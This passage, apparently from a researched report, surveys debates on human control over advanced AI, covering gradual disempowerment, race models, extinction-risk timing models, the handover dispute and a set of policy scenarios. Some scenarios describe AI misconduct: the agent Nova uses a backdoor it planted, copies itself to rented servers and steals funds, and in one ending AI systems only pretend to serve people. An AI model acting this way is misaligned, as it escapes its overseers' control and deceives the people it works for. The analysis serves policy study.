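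Culture changes in a similar way. Until now, people have written the stories, made the arguments and decided which to pass on, and ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to lose them. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without people, and can also act as the friend or adviser who recommends an idea. An idea could then spread because it suits AI systems or keeps people's attention, even if it doesn't benefit people.

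A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has to care whether they can work. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore their citizens because they don't need them for revenue. Automating the work of police and officials would remove another check on the government, as in AI-Dystopia. Citizens could still vote, but their government would lose less by ignoring them.

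Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Voters who want to tax AI profits and share them out need a government that responds to them and a public debate in which human opinion still counts. Firms that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and persuasive media, while governments that restrain automation may fall behind their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to meet their basic needs or to do anything about it, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

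One objection is that owners and voters would not put up with this. If AI systems do what their users ask, users can ask for a warning when their influence starts to shrink and for help in getting it back. A shareholder also keeps the legal right to dismiss the AI that runs the company. Kulveit and colleagues reply that obedient AI does not remove competitive pressure. An honest AI adviser may tell a manager that automation is weakening people's position everywhere, but also that this firm will go bankrupt unless it automates. Legal rights depend on courts and police, whose need for human cooperation is shrinking too.

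Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, described the same mechanism in a lecture at Harvard in the autumn of 2026, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional as *The Silent Consensus*. He imagined a company that does almost everything without human labour, and whose human managers only slow it down, which gives them a powerful reason to step aside. Each decision to delegate makes sense, and nobody has to want the result. Ball also addressed the objection that people do not control the world today, since there is no "we" who decides anything. He agreed that nobody directs the world from the top, but replied that no other species seriously competes with humans for resources, and that humanity could lose this position even though no one person holds it.

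The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has shown how fast the process would happen or how much lost influence people could recover. Some people accept the conclusion without expecting disaster. The AI researcher David Dalrymple called gradual disempowerment "100% inevitable" on The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, but said his estimate of the chance of doom had fallen from above 70 percent in 2022 to under 5 percent.

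Even if people lose influence slowly, there is a last date at which they can reverse the loss, but nobody would notice it passing. Anyone who wants to act in time would need to choose a trigger in advance, such as the share of income that goes to wages falling by a set amount.

### Ordinary institutions and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), two computer scientists at Princeton, think human choices will matter for much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it and expect it to change society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI will be unimportant.

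Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one when arguing about AI. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, individuals and firms start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work to benefit from them. Progress at the first stage can be very fast, while the last takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals and courts also have reason to go slowly, because errors there hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used American tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it.

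Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A capable system can do little until somebody gives it money, access or authority, and organisations usually grant these in stages, after trials. A system that interpreted instructions in a disastrously literal way would probably fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They expect a growing share of human work to be supervising AI, using audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs. Because the future is uncertain, they want governments to build resilience, and they warn that confining powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power.

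*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, an article in the magazine Persuasion, also argues for ordinary regulation. It says that governments dealt with aviation, nuclear energy and recombinant DNA through standards and approval procedures, and that holding AI back could deprive humanity of tools against pandemics or asteroids. This shows that advanced AI could reduce some dangers, but not that people would stay in control of it, which is the point in dispute. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out.

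The argument that adoption will be slow is weakest inside the AI companies. A laboratory that uses AI to build better AI does not have to wait for hospitals or courts, and its managers may give the systems wide access because the work is urgent. As evidence of how fast AI is improving, Infobae reports, Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test that uses freelance jobs of about ten hours. AI systems did under 2 percent of them acceptably a year earlier and do about 40 percent now. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the test measures what AI can do, and that employers may take years to rely on it. That answer is weaker for an AI company using AI in its own research.

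In reply to critics, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the claim that people adopted chatbots faster than any earlier technology. They noted that in August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Counting users therefore exaggerates change, though figures from 2024 are weak evidence about use in late 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that society will have to make painful choices to benefit from AI.

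Narayanan and Kapoor made a larger concession in an essay they wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who expect superintelligence soon. Both groups agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. Their remaining disagreement is largely about whether that will happen. If it does not, institutions have decades to adjust, but if it does, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is much less reassuring.

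### Competition and the claim that nobody can stop

Determinists argue that a company or country with more capable AI gains on its rivals, while one that holds back loses ground until its decisions hardly matter. This leaves only the actors that kept developing AI, and if one of them stops, the others will continue. Determinists conclude that the outcome is already fixed because no single actor can stop the development of AI.

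Even if no laboratory can prevent a dangerous AI system from being built by stopping alone, the laboratories may still be able to prevent it together. Suppose three laboratories are about to build the same system. If one stops, the other two will finish it three months later, so each director can truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. If all three stop, nobody builds it. To conclude that they cannot stop it together, a determinist must also argue that the laboratories could not reach an agreement, could not check that the others were keeping it, or could not prevent newcomers from taking their place. Any of these may be true, but each needs its own evidence.

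Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that there are too many parties to negotiate a slowdown in AI development. In an interview with Tom Reed, he said one could probably list fewer than ten people who could slow development if they agreed to, including heads of laboratories, leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. He added that none of the laboratory heads want to hear this. A short list makes negotiation easier, but one refusal may be enough to wreck an agreement.

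The list will also get longer if AI becomes cheaper to build. If hardware and algorithms improve as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $5 million in five years, and far more than ten people would have to agree. If governments stopped all algorithmic progress while hardware kept improving, the same run would still cost about $1.3 billion. Governments are unlikely to succeed completely, but the comparison shows why Mowshowitz, summarising Christiano's position, says developers should pause algorithmic progress in particular. A group that acts together early can limit how many other people it needs.

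Some determinists treat present incentives as permanent. Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, lists precautions that researchers proposed in 2023, such as slowing development and keeping AI away from external devices. He says these "will obviously never happen" because AI companies make their money by doing the opposite. This explains why no company would take these precautions voluntarily, but a law that bound every company would change what each loses by complying. Researchers use mathematical models of AI races to study when such rules would work.

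A good outcome may require more of people than reaching an agreement. Wei Dai (2019), a writer on LessWrong, compared five hopeful outcomes in *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, partly by how much each relies on people behaving safely. The one he calls the Sovereign Singleton, which resembles Borretti's Singleton, relies on this least, because a cruel or foolish ruler can no longer do much damage once an AI with human values is in charge.

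In two of the other stories, the outcome depends heavily on people. A Pivotal Tool performs one decisive task and then waits for instructions, so its owners must choose the task well and resist using the tool to rule. Corrigible Contenders are obedient AI systems that compete on behalf of many different owners, any of whom could be careless, malicious or manipulated.

Dai's remaining two stories depend on people in other ways. In one, world powers jointly limit AI and use modest systems to improve life while researchers work on safety. This arrangement lasts only as long as the powers keep to the limits. In the other, a leading project uses AI research assistants to extend its lead, and has to do something worthwhile with that lead. Someone who distrusts governments and companies may therefore find the Sovereign Singleton the safest of the five, although it leaves people with the least control.

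### The dispute over handover

By late 2026, the AI industry was arguing publicly about whether people should plan to give up control in this way. Critics called the idea "handoverism". Ball called it the "silent consensus", meaning a widespread belief that human primacy will end, or at least that nobody can describe a convincing alternative. He detests the prospect, and says that some who hold the belief welcome it while others are only resigned to it. He hears the view mostly in whispers or by implication, so his account is weak evidence of how many people hold it.

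The news site Axios attributed a version of it to Anthropic. According to another issue of Mowshowitz's thezvi, unnamed sources told Axios that executives elsewhere objected to an idea they believed was widespread at Anthropic, that people should let superintelligent AI make some of humanity's decisions. Critics took this to be the view of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Amodei flatly denied it. He wrote that turning over government to AI is "a terrible idea" and that the case against autocracy applies word for word to AI rule. He argued that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if such rule produced better decisions. He pointed to his earlier essays, which call for democratic control of AI. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide in a 2023 company presentation, but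 the words were not Amodei's own, and Mowshowitz doubted the company had fully approved the slide.

Others rejected handover too. Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, who once led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence, disavowed the silent consensus. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as writing that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang also said that avoiding a handover would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path.

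Part of the disagreement is about what counts as handing control to AI. Amodei distinguishes AI that runs the world from AI that drives a car, designs a drug or writes a whole program, and he welcomes many uses of the second kind. But Ball argues that the second kind leads to the first, because enough sensible delegation adds up to a loss of control that nobody chose. A sincere refusal to let AI govern does not prevent that. Amodei does propose some limits that would help, such as slowing certain deployments to give people time to adapt and restricting how independently AI may build its successors. He said Anthropic does not expect that its model Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

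Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, was worried about the same loop. According to Mowshowitz, it warned of the risks of a handoff and urged the government to make companies report how much of their AI development they have automated. Without such reports, outsiders might find out only afterwards that a company had stopped supervising the work.

Barak, who co-wrote the five-worlds list, offered the most developed alternative that Mowshowitz discusses. Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, and by keeping well-aligned systems far enough ahead to hold misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. He thinks the industry is not on course to do this. Doing it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

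Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no plan. He writes that every alternative to handover he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence at all. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", observing that organisations that commit themselves to AI have done best and that, whatever their original goals, they end up giving more of themselves to it. This observation describes who wins under present rules and leaves open whether governments could change those rules.

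In an older interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano described why human supervision might be unstable. Suppose an AI recommends a particle accelerator design for reasons in physics that nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens, in which case their approval means little, or refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do. If a rival approves such designs and benefits, people who refuse fall further behind every year.

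A rule that people must understand and approve important decisions would therefore have to be enforced against the same competitive pressure as a ban on superintelligence. The rule might also be harder to check, because inspectors can look for a large data centre but can't easily tell whether a manager who signs an AI's recommendation has understood it. Reports of the kind Apollo Research wants would show how many steps still involve a person, but not whether that person understands what they are approving.

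## Mathematical models in which people choose speed and safety

People who argue about competition rarely state how much danger it adds, or how much of that danger an agreement would remove. Researchers can calculate both if they specify who chooses, what the options are and what each party wants. In some models rival developers choose, and in others society as a whole does. In one model of wages, a government intervenes only after technology has had most of its effect.

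### A race between development teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly determines which team wins, but when µ is small, a team can beat a more capable rival by skimping on safety.

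Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The calculation is shortest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the team's expected gain is εse/µ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), and the probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses total safety.

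If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker teams take larger risks. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. In both cases s is again capped at 1. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster when µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
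|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more information all increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' skill might already be ahead, so it has less reason to take risks than a team that knows it is weak or sees a rival close behind. Risk falls as skill becomes more important. With two fully hostile teams and µ = 2, the three figures in the top row become 0, 33 and 42 percent.

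Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. If teams know only their own capability, e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams but about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Each team controls its own safety level, but one careful team can reduce the risk only slightly. If two fully hostile teams have µ = 1 and no information, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5 in equilibrium, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If one team switches to total safety, the other wins seven times out of eight, and the risk falls to 44 percent. The careful team's chance of building a successful AI drops from 25 to 12.5 percent. If both switch, there is no risk and each has a 50 percent chance of success. Both would therefore benefit from an agreement, but either could then raise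 its own chance to 54 percent by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.8.

This supports the reply to determinists that laboratories acting together may be able to do what none can do alone. It also shows where an outsider could intervene. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging projects, building trust, and steering research towards approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. They acknowledge that some of their advice conflicts, because teams that keep their capabilities secret may find it harder to trust each other.

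The models' most optimistic assumption is that any team can build a completely safe AI if it accepts a lower score. If MIRI is right that developers cannot yet do this at any speed, the safety level s will stay close to 0 whatever the teams agree to, and cooperation would help only if they used it to delay building the system.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) modeled one society instead of rival teams. The society must choose how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but carries a yearly risk d of human extinction. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of exp(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is exp(−dT). Jones simplified the timing by assuming that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever.

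Let u(c) be the welfare a person gets from consuming c in a year, with death counted as zero. Running the AI slightly longer costs d × u(c), because everyone might die. It also brings extra consumption worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. The best time to stop is when the two are equal, which gives

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Call its present level v. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, this value rises by exactly gT while the AI runs. Society should therefore stop when v + gT = g/d, or

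T = 1/d − v/g.

For the United States, Jones put the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. He set g at 10 percent, compared with historical American growth of about 2 percent. If d is 1 percent, T = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Consumption becomes 55 times higher and the chance of survival is exp(−0.4), or about 67 percent, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for the higher consumption. If d is 2 percent, T = 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never run the AI.

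Jones called these two values of d "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to tell them apart. The dividing line is d = g/v, or about 1.7 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, the formula gives a run of less than seven years and a total risk of about 10 percent.

The formula also implies that making the AI safer can raise the total chance of extinction. If engineers halve the yearly risk from 1 to 0.5 percent, the best T rises from 40 to 140 years, and the total chance of extinction rises from 33 to 50 percent. Society runs the AI for longer, which more than cancels the safety gain, because logarithmic utility has no upper limit and people always want to be richer. These preferences also imply that society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result Jones found unappealing.

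More risk-averse preferences give very different answers. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility corresponds to γ = 1, and above that, welfare has a limit that no amount of wealth can exceed. With d at 1 percent and γ = 2, society runs the AI for 4.5 years, becomes 57 percent richer and accepts a total risk of 4 percent. With γ = 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2 percent. Greater risk aversion doesn't change whether society should start, because Jones kept v at 6 throughout. A yearly risk of 2 percent is too high to start in every case.

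Longer lives could justify more risk than greater wealth does. Jones also considered a one-time gamble in which everyone either dies immediately or enjoys the benefits of AI. With γ = 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth, and only up to 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. If AI also halves the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, the limit for 10 percent growth rises to 29 percent, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of death, while extra consumption matters less as people get richer.

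Even people who agree on the risk may want different things. A poor person gains more from extra consumption than a rich one and may reasonably accept a larger gamble, while an old or ill person has more to gain from new medicine. Jones's model gives society a single set of preferences, so it can't represent these disagreements. It also treats the certain death of a tenth of the population the same as a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, because each individual's risk is the same. Many people care about the difference, since only the second could end humanity.

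### Waiting for AI to become safer

Jones noted that his model left out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk falls. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, extended the model to cover pauses. In 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the table of best pauses, and said that after the correction, pausing was best in some cases.

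*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats waiting as the central choice and longer life as the main benefit. Bostrom compares an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence to 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch with an extinction risk of x raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 percent.

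That figure compares launching now with never launching, and an average can hide who bears the loss. Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the share of the population expected to die. A launch certain to kill 96 percent of people would then pass the test, because the survivors' long lives would raise the average to 56 years. He also recognises that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. When he allows for this caution, the best waiting times become somewhat longer.

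If safety research lowers the risk each year, the choice is about when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), p₀ the extinction risk today and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the result is negative. This amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, people should wait about nine years. From 20 percent they should wait eight months, and from 10 percent they should launch immediately. At 19 percent, another year of research would remove about two percentage points of risk, while each person would have a slightly greater chance of dying that year from something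 else.

Slow progress on safety can make an early launch look better, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If research removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk each year, the launch level rises to 69 percent, so people facing a 50 percent risk should not wait at all.

All of this counts only people alive now. In an opening note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the question of which date would best protect humanity's long-term survival. Including future generations could change the answer completely, because people not yet born cannot die of old age during a delay, but extinction would prevent them from ever living. Jones found that giving the future more weight can also raise the acceptable risk. If AI halves the death rate, future people live longer too, and in one of his examples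 the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent.

Bostrom's more detailed models separate reaching AGI from deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore often to pause at that point for a few months to a few years, depending on the results of safety tests.

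The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but he advises moving quickly towards AGI in his summary. That advice depends heavily on leaving future generations out of the calculation.

### Wages when technology sets the pace

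In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), people have much less influence over what happens. The two economists divide human work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing a machine needs to do them. An automation index marks the most complex task that machines can perform. The index grows exponentially at a fixed rate, much as computing power has, and nobody in the model decides how fast.

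Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. If the stock of machines and other capital stays the same, wages therefore rise at first and later fall. Labour remains scarce only while the ratio of capital to labour is greater than F/(1 − F), where F is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this scarcity ends when F reaches 10/11, or 91 percent. After that, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

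The fall can be sudden. In one example with this ratio, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then soon drop by about 85 percent. Workers who judged the effects of automation by their own pay would have no warning until shortly before the fall.

Saving can delay or prevent this, because new capital makes labour relatively scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it. For the two AGI scenarios, they use the range of 5 to 20 years that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

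| Scenario | Which tasks machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Another 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | They keep rising, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
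| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose, a collapse leaves wages at a little over a third of their initial level, while output grows by up to 18 percent a year. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, attributes the differences between the scenarios to the complexity of human tasks and the speed of AI progress. People can only discover how complex the tasks are, whereas companies and governments can influence the speed of progress, but these simulations fix both in advance.

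In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh consider that societies might choose to reserve some jobs for people even when machines could do them. They call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They doubt that all of these jobs would last, because it might become hard to defend keeping human judges if machines were demonstrably fairer.

They also imagined a government that limits automation in order to maximise wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government does nothing for about 14 years, because automation is still helping workers, and then slows automation down. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first, but the economy eventually loses almost all the output it could have produced.

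Slowing automation does not always help workers. If some tasks always remain for people, the same starting values imply that wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Below that rate, faster automation raises wage growth. Wages stop growing only at 18 percent or more. Before deciding whether to slow automation, a government would need to know whether it was above or below the rate that maximizes wage growth.

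Other extensions change the outlook for workers through factors that nobody in the model chooses. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, workers eventually lose their scarcity value even under business as usual. If machines also automate research, technology may improve so quickly that wages rise again after a collapse.

Korinek and Suh's model leaves out the largest human choice, which is what governments decide about ownership and taxes. The model has a single representative household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so the household becomes richer even when its wages collapse. Real people own very different amounts of capital, so a wage collapse could lead to Borretti's Permanent Underclass or leave everyone comfortable, depending on what governments decide. The model shows when people would start to depend on those decisions, but not who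 would make them.

### One decision-maker or several

Jones and Bostrom both calculated what a single decision-maker should do. The best choice can be different when countries decide separately. In an invented variation on Jones's model with logarithmic utility, two identical countries each decide how long to run their own AI, and each AI adds 1 percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction that both countries share. A single society facing the combined risk of 2 percent a year would never start. But each country can remove only the 1 percent from its own AI, so its best choice is to run it for 40 years, whatever the other does.

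If both follow this reasoning, humanity's chance of survival is exp(−0.8), or about 45 percent. On a scale where life at today's consumption scores 6, each country's expected welfare falls to 4.5. If only one country went ahead, it would score 6.7 and the other 4.0. Both would gain from a binding agreement not to start, but the calculation cannot show whether they could negotiate one or detect cheating. Experiments in which people play out such races provide some evidence on that.

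Jones set aside the question of how anyone could shut AI down. Bostrom wrote that nobody has full control over when AGI arrives, and listed many ways a pause could backfire. For example, research might move to less cooperative countries or into military programmes, or a temporary halt might become permanent. His calculations give a good launch date for someone able to set it, but a government with less control could make matters worse by aiming for the same date.

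The leading developer can pause for extra safety work until a rival catches up, which takes less cooperation than any other kind of pause. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it requires no new regulator and ends by itself. But he also says it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. A developer acting alone could therefore manage only the shortest of the pauses he recommends, and anything longer would need its rivals or a government to take part.

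## Written scenarios and their branch points

A mathematical model can give the best date for slowing AI down, but it leaves out how anyone learns of the danger, who argues against acting, and what happens after someone orders a slowdown. A scenario written out in full has to include these events. Such scenarios commonly take one of two forms. A policy set describes several futures so that officials can test their plans against each one. A dated narrative follows one course of events, often month by month, to a point where it branches.

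### How the Centre for Future Generations chose its futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the European set introduced earlier, arranges five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how many developers lead it. Each scenario follows one storyline until a date between early 2027 and early 2030, then splits into two endings.

Three of the nine yes-or-no conditions behind the scenarios are plainly decisions: whether somebody releases a very powerful model's weights, whether the United States and China launch large projects to beat each other, and whether governments sign a safety treaty. Two are mostly technical facts: whether AI agents work reliably and whether they can automate AI research. Safeguards against misuse and a working alignment method depend on both effort and luck. America's lead over China and one developer's lead over the rest result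 from the combined decisions of many people.

Public opinion is not one of the nine conditions. The Centre for Future Generations considered a backlash in which more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to shut down AI progress completely, but classed it as a cause that works through other conditions, mainly by making a treaty more likely or by ending the growth of AI models. In the stories, voters therefore mostly put pressure on other actors. In Arms Race, they demand openness about secret government projects and achieve little. They achieve more in Diplomacy, where people who refuse to use AI grow from a fringe into a movement of millions and begin to influence European policy.

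The way the Centre selected its futures makes human choices look more important than a neutral sample would. It picked both the factors and their combinations partly for their relevance to high-stakes policy decisions. The resulting scenarios can illustrate what a decision might lead to, but they aren't evidence that decisions will matter.

The Centre also excluded every future in which America and China race without automated AI research, reasoning that neither would then treat AI as a national security priority. But the two governments could still race because they wrongly expected AI research to be automated, and the Centre's scenarios leave out that possibility.

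The Centre added at least one branch in response to outside reviewers. In the first version of Arms Race, state-backed competition led naturally to open conflict. The reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so the Centre wrote a second ending. In the published version, whether the race ends in war depends on what a few leaders choose.

### What decides the ten endings

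| Scenario | Ending | What leads to it | Choice or fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau: AI runs into technical limits | A Bright Winter | A huge training run in 2027 brings only modest gains | Fact |
| Plateau | Decentralised Mayhem | The run works, a rival releases a similar model, and outsiders remove its safeguards | Fact, then choices |
| Big AI: a few American companies dominate | The Agent Economy | Washington bans open release of large models; Europe backs open ones, and a European company builds a competitive model | Choices, with some technical luck |
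| Big AI | Silicon Blackmail | Washington extends its ban abroad, Brussels retaliates, and American companies suspend their services | Choices |
| Diplomacy: an AI accident brings governments together | Licensed Utopia | Researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and governments agree on a licensing treaty | Fact, then choices |
| Diplomacy | Unstable Pause | Developers adopt designs whose reasoning people can't read, alignment falls behind, and both powers loosen their pause | Both |
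| Arms Race: America and China compete for military advantage | Hot War | China invades Taiwan | Choice |
| Arms Race | Multipolar World | China blockades Taiwan, and America makes concessions | Choices |
| Take-off: AI automates its own development | The Cognitive Revolution | The AI systems running the economy still act broadly in people's interests | Fact |
| Take-off | Loss of Control | Most of those systems were only pretending to | Fact |

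The slowest and fastest scenarios both branch on a fact that nobody in the story can change by the time they branch. The three in between depend much more on what governments do.

In Plateau, an invented company called FrontierAI pins its remaining hopes on a training run that uses five times as much computing power as any public model did. If the run disappoints, AI shares crash, investors leave, and people get time to adapt to cheap and useful tools. If it succeeds, the human choices come after the run. Four months later, another company, OmniAI, has a similar model. It hesitates to release the weights, then releases them with new safeguards and without the software that makes the model a reliable agent. European governments rely on open models for public services and see no reason to intervene.

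In December 2027, a group of researchers removes the safeguards, and criminals start using the altered model for automated hacking. Some months later, the American, European and Chinese governments ban the open publication of models above a certain size, but by then it is too late to recall OmniAI's model.

The technical failure produces the happier ending, partly because of how the Centre built the set. It had left out worlds with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, so a successful run followed by an open release could hardly end well. Plateau also assumes that AI agents lose track during long tasks. The Centre stopped adding events in April 2025, and recent results on the freelance-job test that Christiano cited fit that assumption badly.

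### Governments in the middle of the range

Big AI branches on how far Washington's restrictions on open models reach. In The Agent Economy, the restrictions apply only within the United States, and Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open. A European company then trains a competitive model, so customers can leave the American platforms. In Silicon Blackmail, Washington also claims authority over training runs abroad and threatens countries that disobey with tighter controls on chips. European users and businesses are left with no good alternative to American AI.

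The Centre has published two versions of what happens next. In the web version, the European Commission refuses to give in, and the American companies start to pause their operations across the continent. In the PDF edition, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the European Union weakens its planned rules after months of negotiation. The companies then threaten to leave individual American states that want to audit AI used in hiring and lending. Each state fears losing the services to its neighbours, although the states together might prefer stricter rules. The companies keep their power in both versions. In these scenarios, whether one government stands firm matters less than whether it has another supplier or acts jointly with other governments before businesses become dependent.

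Diplomacy starts with an accident. A user tells an AI agent called Nova to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor it had created in its developer's systems months earlier, copies itself to rented servers, and steals about $140,000 before anyone stops it. The damage is small, but within weeks AI safety is at the top of diplomatic agendas, and governments hold a summit and pay for joint research. The scenario explicitly assumes that a crisis brings about international cooperation, so it isn't evidence that a real accident would have that effect. It shows what officials might want to have ready if one did.

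In 2029 a cautious developer, EthosAI, asks the American and Chinese governments to ban models above a certain level of capability, including models that companies use only internally. The two presidents agree to restrict only public releases, which each side can check. They let internal development continue, because neither trusts the other to stop. This agreement is in force in both endings.

In Unstable Pause, the pause hinders safety work. Scientists outside the leading companies cannot study the companies' models because nobody may release them, and developers have switched to systems that no longer reason in readable text. After two years, a new American president allows FrontierAI to run a limited number of research agents in secure government facilities, and China does the same within days.

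Licensed Utopia depends on a discovery. In October 2029, researchers find a way to detect whether a model is being deceptive, and six months later they have a reliable remedy. Governments could fund this research but could not guarantee its success. Their policies afterwards are more clearly their own choice. They license the most advanced developers, tax them at 25 percent, and review the permitted capability level every year, requiring a supermajority to raise it. After a foreign government tries to steal a model, they suspend new licences. This is one of the few places in the set where people make a large decision and can still revise it.

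The branch point in Arms Race comes closest to a pure choice. In July 2028, China's president proposes that both countries pause military AI. Washington refuses because it has no way to check compliance. A month later, China either lands troops on Taiwan or surrounds the island with ships. If it invades, both sides' largely automated command systems launch retaliatory strikes within seconds, and people lose most of their influence over the war.

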